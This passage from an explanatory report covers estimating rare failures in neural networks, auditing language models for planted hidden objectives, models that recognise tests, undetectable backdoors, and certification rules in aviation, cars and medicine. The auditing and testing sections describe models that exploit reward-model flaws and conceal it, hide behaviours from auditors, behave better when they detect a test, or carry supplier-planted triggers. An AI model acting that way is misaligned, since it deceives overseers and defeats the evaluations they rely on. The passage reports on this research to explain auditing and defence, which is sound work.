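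In networks with 256 units per layer, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The advantage with four layers was largest for rare events. Using as much computation as 5,695 random runs, the method estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a typical error below 30%. For events much rarer than one in 5,695, sampling with that many runs is worse than guessing zero. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center says in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* that its programs often take longer than sampling on an actual computer, because it has not seriously tried to make them fast.

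Random weights make the problem much easier because the activations stay close to a bell curve. Training creates particular connections between units, and a rare but dangerous behaviour would presumably depend on these connections. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) doesn't yet know how to track them. Its post *AlgZoo* discusses a trained network with only 432 parameters and says that matching sampling on it would be "a major research breakthrough". ACAS Xu's networks are about 30 times larger, and language models are millions of times larger than those.

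ARC has also opened the problem to outsiders through a contest. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, entries close on 17 October 2026. The contest uses random networks, now with 16 layers of 1,024 units each. AIcrowd describes methods for trained networks as the ultimate goal and as "remarkably hard".

Two other problems would remain even if ARC succeeded with trained networks. The first is the test oracle, which has to decide which outputs count as catastrophic. ARC acknowledges that a capable model might produce a harmful output that the oracle mistakes for a harmless one. The second is the choice of inputs, because there is no formula for the distribution of text that people will type into a chatbot, as there is for random numbers. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) proposes to learn the input distribution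 from samples while analysing the model only through its weights, because training may have optimised the model to fool a tester, but nobody has optimised the inputs to do so. This approach is reasonable, but ARC says it has spent very little time on the details.

### Auditors look for a planted objective

Some developers have tested how well people with today's tools can find a problem deliberately put into a full-size model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describe training a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. The model did not admit to this when asked. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective.

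The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send prompts and read the replies, did not. The successful teams' techniques included searching the training data, writing prompts designed to provoke odd behaviour, and using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents the model's activations as a combination of a few patterns from a large set. Many of these patterns respond to a recognisable subject, so an auditor can look for ones that seem out of place, such as a pattern for text about flaws in reward models.

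The experiment doesn't show that auditors need the weights, because the teams that had the weights also had the training data. The data described the flaws that the model had learned to exploit, so a team that found those passages would have most of the answer without looking at an activation. There were also only four teams. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, it would be the team without access a quarter of the time. A better design would give some teams only the data and others only the weights.

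A larger comparison has since been less favourable to internal tools. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring a particular country. The models don't reveal these behaviours when an auditor asks directly. The auditor was an AI program that investigated each model with whichever set of tools the team gave it. The most effective tools relied on outputs alone, using helper models to write many different prompts for the model under investigation.

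The results are compatible. A behaviour that shows up in many conversations, like flattery, is easy to catch with enough varied prompts, so internal tools add little. They should help more when the behaviour is rare or its purpose is not obvious from any single reply. The auditing program may also have been better at reading text than at interpreting activations, in which case its results are weak evidence of what a skilled person could do with the same tools.

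In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues planted some behaviours by training models on made-up documents and others by training them on example conversations. The behaviours planted with documents were easier to find. Models that were better trained not to reveal their behaviour were harder to audit. All the faults in both experiments were planted, so the auditors' success rates may not carry over to faults that arise by accident in ordinary training. Auditors of a planted fault also know there is something to find, unlike a developer checking a new model.

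### When the model can tell that it is a test

A language model may be able to detect from a prompt's wording that it is probably being tested, and its answer may depend on that. The test inputs are then unrepresentative, even if they match real use in every other way. An image network, by contrast, has no use for the fact that its images come from a simulator.

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer in 1% of the cases that it takes to be real use and never when it detects a test. It mistakes one test in a thousand for real use. Each test then has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, so 10,000 tests would all pass about 90% of the time. If they did, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, although the true rate in use could be as high as 100 in 10,000. Running more tests of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate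 of the failure rate under testing.

More realistic tests help, and replaying prompts from actual use may help most, but some conditions are hard to fake. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk from October 2025, Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A tester can write a false date in the prompt, but this might not trigger a model that looks for better evidence, such as news it can cross-check. Importance sampling would have the same difficulty, since it has to produce an input that sets off the behaviour. A method that works from the weights might not need such an input. If the network has learned to react to a date in 2032, the mechanism must already be in the weights, and ARC hopes that its estimates will one day reveal it during training, even if the model behaves well on every training input.

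Developers can already use a cruder technique. They look for activations that distinguish tests from ordinary conversations, suppress them, and run the tests again. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), published with the model, reports that doing this made the model misbehave more often in some tests. This suggests that recognising tests had made its results look somewhat better than they should. The size of the effect is difficult to interpret, because altering activations can also damage a model in ways unrelated to test recognition. If the misbehaviour rate had stayed the same, that could have meant only that the researchers had suppressed the wrong activations.

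This use of internals is more modest than a proof or an estimated failure rate, but it is probably the most practical one at present. Evaluators still judge the model by its outputs and use the weights to check one of the test's assumptions.

### Faults that a supplier hides on purpose

So far, the fault has come from training that went wrong or from researchers who wanted auditors to find it. A hostile supplier would try to hide a fault. Cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, someone who controls a model's training can plant a fault that they can trigger but that no feasible number of queries will reveal.

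Access to the weights does not solve the problem in general. ARC points out that most cryptographers believe a strong form of obfuscation is possible, in which any program can be rewritten so that nobody with realistic computing power can learn more from the rewritten code than from its inputs and outputs. A neural network is also a program, so if a supplier could disguise its weights this way, an auditor with the weights would in the worst case learn no more than one without them.

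These results show what a determined opponent could achieve in principle, and they don't imply that ordinary training hides anything so well. The successful teams in the Anthropic experiment found an objective that Marks and colleagues had trained the model to conceal. A developer auditing its own model is in a much better position than a customer auditing someone else's.

ARC's answer is to record each new structure as training adds it to the weights, and to use these records to improve its estimates instead of relying on the finished weights. A disguise works because it removes the traces of how the program came to be, but a record of each step would preserve them. This is still only a plan, and ARC says it doesn't fully understand any non-trivial example of the problem.

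The same reasoning supports some precautions that need no new mathematics. A developer can keep the training data and code, record who changed them, and restrict who can. Customers who can't trust the supplier can ask for those records, or retrain the model on data they have examined. They can also limit the damage by putting a separate program, from another source, between the model and anything dangerous it might operate. Such a program can stop some of a fault's effects without finding the fault, like the device that blocks sudden steering commands in openpilot.

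## What aviation, road and medical rules ask for

A regulator can withhold approval until it has seen a supplier's training records, while a customer may have to do without them. The newer rules for learned components rely heavily on these records, partly because a regulator can learn very little about a neural network from the usual evidence for aircraft software.

### Covering every line of code

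The evidence used to certify aircraft software follows DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA published in 2011. Engineers write requirements, trace each one to the code that implements it, and derive tests from the requirements. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that engineers also examine how the software handles failed equipment, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data.

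While the tests run, a tool records which code they reach. The required coverage depends on the worst effect a failure could have:

| Level | Worst effect | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|
| A | catastrophic | every condition, shown to change the outcome by itself |
| B | hazardous | both outcomes of every decision |
| C | major | every statement |
| D | minor | no set coverage of the code |

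A programmer implementing the rule "if the landing gear is up and the height is below 500 feet, sound the alarm" might type "or" instead of "and". A test with the gear up at 400 feet runs the alarm statement and passes, which is enough for level C. Adding a test with the gear down at 600 feet covers both outcomes, as level B requires, and also passes. Level A needs two tests that differ only in the gear and two that differ only in the height, which takes three tests in total: gear up at 400 feet, gear down at 400 feet, and gear up at 600 feet. The second and third expose the error, because the alarm sounds when it should not. A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 tests, compared with 1,024 to test every combination.

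Coverage analysis also reveals code that the requirements-based tests never run. When this happens, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

The program that runs a neural network consists mostly of a few loops that multiply, add and calculate max(0, z). In the two-unit network used earlier to explain proofs, the input x = 0.5 switches one unit on and leaves the other off, so a single test exercises both outcomes of the only decision in the code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer say in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that, for networks in general, one test case can give 100% coverage. Replacing all the weights with random numbers would make a network useless but hardly affect its coverage. Measuring coverage can still help find mistakes in the loops, but the network's behaviour depends on the weights, which the loops treat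 as data.

### A landing aid under EASA's guidance

EASA's replacement is "learning assurance", which extends the checks to the data and the training. Its main text is a concept paper. The second issue, EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, is 283 pages long. Level 1 systems assist people, level 2 systems work with them as a team, and level 3 systems act with more autonomy. These levels are separate from levels A to D, which classify the effects of a failure.

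In a hypothetical landing aid, a network finds the corners of the runway in a camera image. A conventional program then calculates how far the aircraft is above or below the correct approach path and shows the result to the pilots, who fly the aircraft. In fog, they might follow a wrong indication into the ground, which would put the network at level A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as saying that it will initially accept no learned components at those levels, and at other levels only those produced by offline supervised learning. Offline supervised learning means training on examples with known answers before the system enters service. The maker therefore restricts the aid to daylight approaches on which the pilots can see the runway, and argues for level C.

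The maker then has to define the operating conditions, such as runway widths, sun angles and rain, and show that its images cover them. It must set standards for the completeness and accuracy of the data and its labels, which mark the positions of the runway corners. It must also keep records that link the final weights to the data and training run that produced them. These records, which are neither outputs nor weights, could reveal problems that a test on images from the same collection would miss, such as every rainy image coming from one airport.

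The concept paper also calls for a "quantifiable" bound on generalisation, that is, on how much worse the network might do on new images than on the ones used to measure it. In a standard bound, with probability 1 − δ, the error rate on new images exceeds the measured one by no more than

√[(ln H + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)],

where n is the number of independent images and H is the number of networks that the developers could have ended up with by using those images. If they finish the network before opening a separate test set, H is 1. With 10,000 test images and 95% confidence, the margin is then 1.2 percentage points. The rule of three gives a tighter limit if there are no errors at all.

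The same formula can be applied to the training images, but it then has to allow for every network that training could have selected. A network with a million weights of eight bits each has 2 to the power 8,000,000 possible versions. Even with a million training images, the margin is 167 percentage points, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Theorists have tighter formulas, but for a large image network the most usable bound usually comes from a separate test set. EASA supports MLEAP, a research project on practical ways to meet this objective.

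The maker also has to test robustness to noise and unusual conditions. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA is still exploring formal methods and runtime monitors as ways to comply, so a proof about the landing aid would be welcome but not required. Developers need to understand the network well enough to trace and justify its behaviour, and EASA expects additional safety measures where full understanding is impossible. Developers can use heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the network's output. A heatmap that highlights the runway's corners is weak evidence, because the network can rely on the right part of the image and still calculate the wrong position.

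One of these objectives requires developers to show that converting a network for a small flight computer did not degrade it. They train the network on powerful computers and then convert it, often by storing the weights with fewer digits. Comparing outputs with a reference works well here because developers can run the same images through both versions, as in comma.ai's model replay.

Finally, the aid has to record data in service so that the maker can monitor its safety and investigators can reconstruct an accident. If the maker moves the network to a new chip, it has to work out which objectives it must meet again. If it retrains the network to recognise snow-covered runways, the old approval does not automatically cover the new weights.

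### From guidance to binding rules

EASA's concept paper is not binding by itself. *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), an EASA special condition attached to the certification rules for small aircraft, gave the paper's first issue legal force in particular projects. The condition requires an applicant with a learned component to meet every applicable objective.

General rules are still being prepared. In November 2025, EASA responded to the European Union's AI Act with a proposal, NPA 2025-07, which says the new rules should maintain the current level of safety. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers levels 1 and 2. The proposal allows supervised learning and unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in data without given answers. It leaves generative AI and reinforcement learning for later. Reinforcement learning,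 which was used to train KataGo, trains a system through the results of its own actions.

By September 2026, the comment period had closed but EASA had not yet published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal is to apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. The June 2026 version of EASA's concept paper added reinforcement learning and level 3 systems, so its guidance now covers more than its proposed rules do.

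Industry and regulators are also writing a joint standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, to complement DO-178C. It adds a stage, before the usual software and hardware stages, that covers data, training and checking the trained model. Bezzecchi and colleagues say the first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. Engineers would also have to check that the network still performs in the complete system as it did after training.

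The committee's slides, from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), gave June 2026 as the target date for ED-324. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the standard as a draft, now due on 31 December 2026. It also lists an analysis of what reinforcement learning would require, expected by mid-2027. The landing aid's maker can prepare for ED-324 but cannot yet rely on a published edition.

The FAA has preferred to learn from individual projects. It has asked applicants to set requirements for six characteristics of a trained model: precision, behaviour inside and outside its intended conditions, expected error, confidence, sensitivity to changes in the input, and completeness of the data. A tester could measure most of these from outputs alone, but would need access to the data to check its completeness.

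### A safety case for a driverless car

Car makers can follow ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification on safety and artificial intelligence that ISO published in 2024. It supplements ISO 26262, which deals with failures in a car's electronics. In *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, Fink, Adiego and colleagues count it among the few standards that deal with learned components, and say that these standards recommend formal methods for high-risk systems.

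The recommended work has three steps. A safety engineer first states what must not happen, such as the car leaving its lane. A control engineer turns this into a numerical limit, such as staying within half a metre of the lane's centre. A specialist in formal methods then writes a property that a solver can check. All three steps are feasible for a controller that receives position and speed, but the third is not feasible for a camera-based controller. Fink and colleagues note that most solvers are limited to local robustness, so following the recommendation may produce proofs that cover few of the conditions on the road.

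The United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted its first binding regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists it as Regulation 185, which deals with the approval of vehicles before sale. The forum also adopted a parallel text for countries where makers certify their own cars, including the United States. That text takes effect in a country only when that country writes it into national law.

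According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the second text requires a maker to have a safety management system, to test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and to continue monitoring after release. The maker must also write a safety case, a structured argument that links each claim about safety to evidence. For example, a maker might claim that its cars wait for school buses and support this with simulated encounters, track tests and a record of violations per encounter.

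The tests evaluate the driving system's behavior, and neither text specifically requires proofs or an inspection of the weights. Besides passing the tests, the maker has to show how it manages safety and why its tests cover the intended roads.

UN vehicle regulations generally require manufacturers to report changes to an approved vehicle, and the approval authority then decides whether to require new tests. Under an older regulation, No. 156, manufacturers must check whether a software update affects anything the authority approved. That can be hard to judge, as in Waymo's school-bus recall, where the feature behind the harmful decision had not itself changed.

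### A scan reader that its maker may update

In the United States, a company that changes a cleared medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness normally has to file a new submission. That discourages makers from retraining, even when they have better data. A law from December 2022 allows the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The maker can then release the updates the plan describes without another submission.

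The FDA's final guidance on these plans, from December 2024, specifies three parts:

- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes.

The updated device must stay within its intended use, so a device for analyzing brain scans could not be changed this way to analyze chest scans.

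Imagine software that flags suspected bleeding in CT scans of the head. Its plan allows the maker to retrain it on images from new scanner models. Before each release, the maker must test the new version on 400 scans with bleeding, and the share it detects must not fall. (A real plan would also limit false alarms.)

| Kind of bleed | Scans | Old version detects | New version detects |
|---|---|---|---|
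| Large | 360 | 338 | 352 |
| Small | 40 | 34 | 26 |
| All | 400 | 372 (93%) | 378 (94.5%) |

The update passes, although it misses 14 of the 40 small bleeds instead of six. It would have failed if the plan had set a separate limit for small bleeds. The FDA can best insist on such a limit when it reviews the plan, because it will not review each update.

Fixing the criteria in advance is a strength. Unlike the learned dashboard monitor's developers, the maker of a scan reader can't decide after seeing the results which misses are harmless and still release the update under the plan.

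The main statistical danger is repeated use of the same test scans. Suppose a version that is no better than the old one has a 5% chance of passing a test for improvement by luck. If the maker tries 20 such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The FDA, in its guidance, asks makers to explain how they will separate test data from training data, but a plan also needs either to limit reuse of the test set or to require fresh scans.

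The law also requires a competitor that seeks clearance by comparison with this scan reader to use the version the FDA originally cleared, not one the maker updated under its plan. This keeps a series of small losses in quality from becoming the new standard for other companies.

The FDA's rules come closest to accepting output testing as sufficient. The maker must document its data and retraining, but the decision to release an update depends mainly on test results. The FDA does not require a proof about the weights of software that reads scans, and it did not generally require one for reconstruction software.

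| Rules | Are output tests enough? | Evidence from the weights | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper | no, also data and training records | some insight expected, proof optional | new assessment |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | no, also a safety argument | formal methods recommended for high risk | maker revises its argument |
| UN Regulation 185 | no, also a safety case and management system | no specific requirement | authority decides |
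| FDA change control plan | nearly, with documented data and methods | no general requirement | no new submission if the update follows the plan |

### Learned functions that regulators have approved

The FDA has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use machine learning, many of them for reading or improving scans. Very few machine-learning systems have been certified for use in aviation, and those perform modest tasks.

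On 29 December 2025, ANAC, Brazil's aviation regulator, announced a special condition for artificial intelligence in connection with a runway alert system from the aircraft maker Embraer. The system warns pilots if the aircraft may not stop before the end of the runway, but it cannot operate the controls. It uses multilayer perceptrons, the same simple kind of network as in ACAS Xu, and their weights don't change in service.

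Embraer announced on 17 July 2026 that EASA had certified its runway alert for the E-Jet E2 family (de Vries, 2026, *EASA Certifies Embraer's Runway Overrun Alert System for the E2 Jet Family*). De Vries does not mention neural networks, and AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer's E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026) refers only to "predictive algorithms". The alert is very likely the same learned system, since its name and purpose match and ANAC had certified it first. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois had also named runway alerts as a likely first application. If it is the same system, both ANAC and EASA have now certified a learned function for airliners.

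Neither regulator appears to have published the test results behind its decision. But the task is much easier to check than camera guidance. As a simplified example, an aircraft that touches down at 70 metres a second and slows by 2 metres a second every second needs

70² / (2 × 2) = 1,225 metres

to stop. If only 1,100 metres of runway remain, the system should give a warning. Engineers can calculate a reference output like this for any combination of speed, weight and runway condition, and a network with so few inputs may also be small enough for a formal proof. The approval is good evidence that a learned component can meet aviation rules, but not that a camera-based one can.

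The FAA and Collins Aerospace have agreed on how to show that another small network complies. The network recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot and replaces a slower conventional algorithm, whose answers could likewise serve as a reference. The approved document describes the acceptable evidence, including the training data, the training process and test results, but it does not certify a product. Collins chose a level D function so that it and the FAA could work out what evidence was needed at low risk.

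Camera-based systems have taken longer. Warwick wrote in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that the Swiss company Daedalean hoped to certify a system for spotting other aircraft by early 2025. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* later gave early 2026 as a possible date for a traffic detection system, which EASA would keep assessing in service. No certificate seems to have been announced.

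### Too weak or unworkable

The FAA worries that ED-324 focuses too much on how developers build a model and not enough on evaluating the finished one. The objection is serious because a team can label its data carefully, document every step and still produce a network that fails in low sun. EASA's concept paper partly addresses this by requiring tests on independent data. But *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) argues that EASA gives limited guidance on how to turn a system's operating conditions into requirements for its network. Two makers of landing aids could therefore define "daylight" differently and both claim to comply.

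The FIA, the international motoring federation, cautions in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* against treating the new rules for road vehicles as "definitive validation" of the technology. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) presents common rules as a way to build trust. That trust will depend on how closely authorities examine manufacturers' safety cases, which can be long and well organised but rest on unrepresentative tests.

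Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, warn that unless the FAA and EASA agree on a common process, the cost of certifying twice would probably keep machine learning out of aircraft. They have a commercial interest in cheaper approval, but they ask for one set of rules rather than weaker ones. They recommend joint pilot projects and mutual recognition of findings.

Excluding levels A and B also rules out many of the functions where companies most want to use learning, but the amount of testing these functions would need supports that caution. For a whole aircraft system, regulators usually expect a major failure less than once in 100,000 hours and a hazardous one less than once in ten million. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets the first limit takes 300,000 hours without a failure. A hundred aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need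 one year to show this and a century to show that the system meets the second limit. The limit for catastrophic failures, less than once in a billion hours, is a hundred times stricter than the limit for hazardous ones. Regulators do not apply these rates directly to software, but the rates indicate where output testing stops being a realistic substitute for other evidence.

EASA's initial limit is harder to defend for networks that engineers can analyse by other means. Collision-avoidance software on airliners is normally level B, so the limit would exclude a network like ACAS Xu, for which solvers have proved several properties over whole ranges of inputs. The camera-based landing aid could qualify at level C, although nobody can specify which images it might receive. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report from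 the US transport department's library, describes collision avoidance as a promising use whose certification remains uncertain. A rule that considered both the effect of a failure and the strength of the available proof could admit some small networks at level B if the proofs covered whole encounters, which those for ACAS Xu don't yet do.
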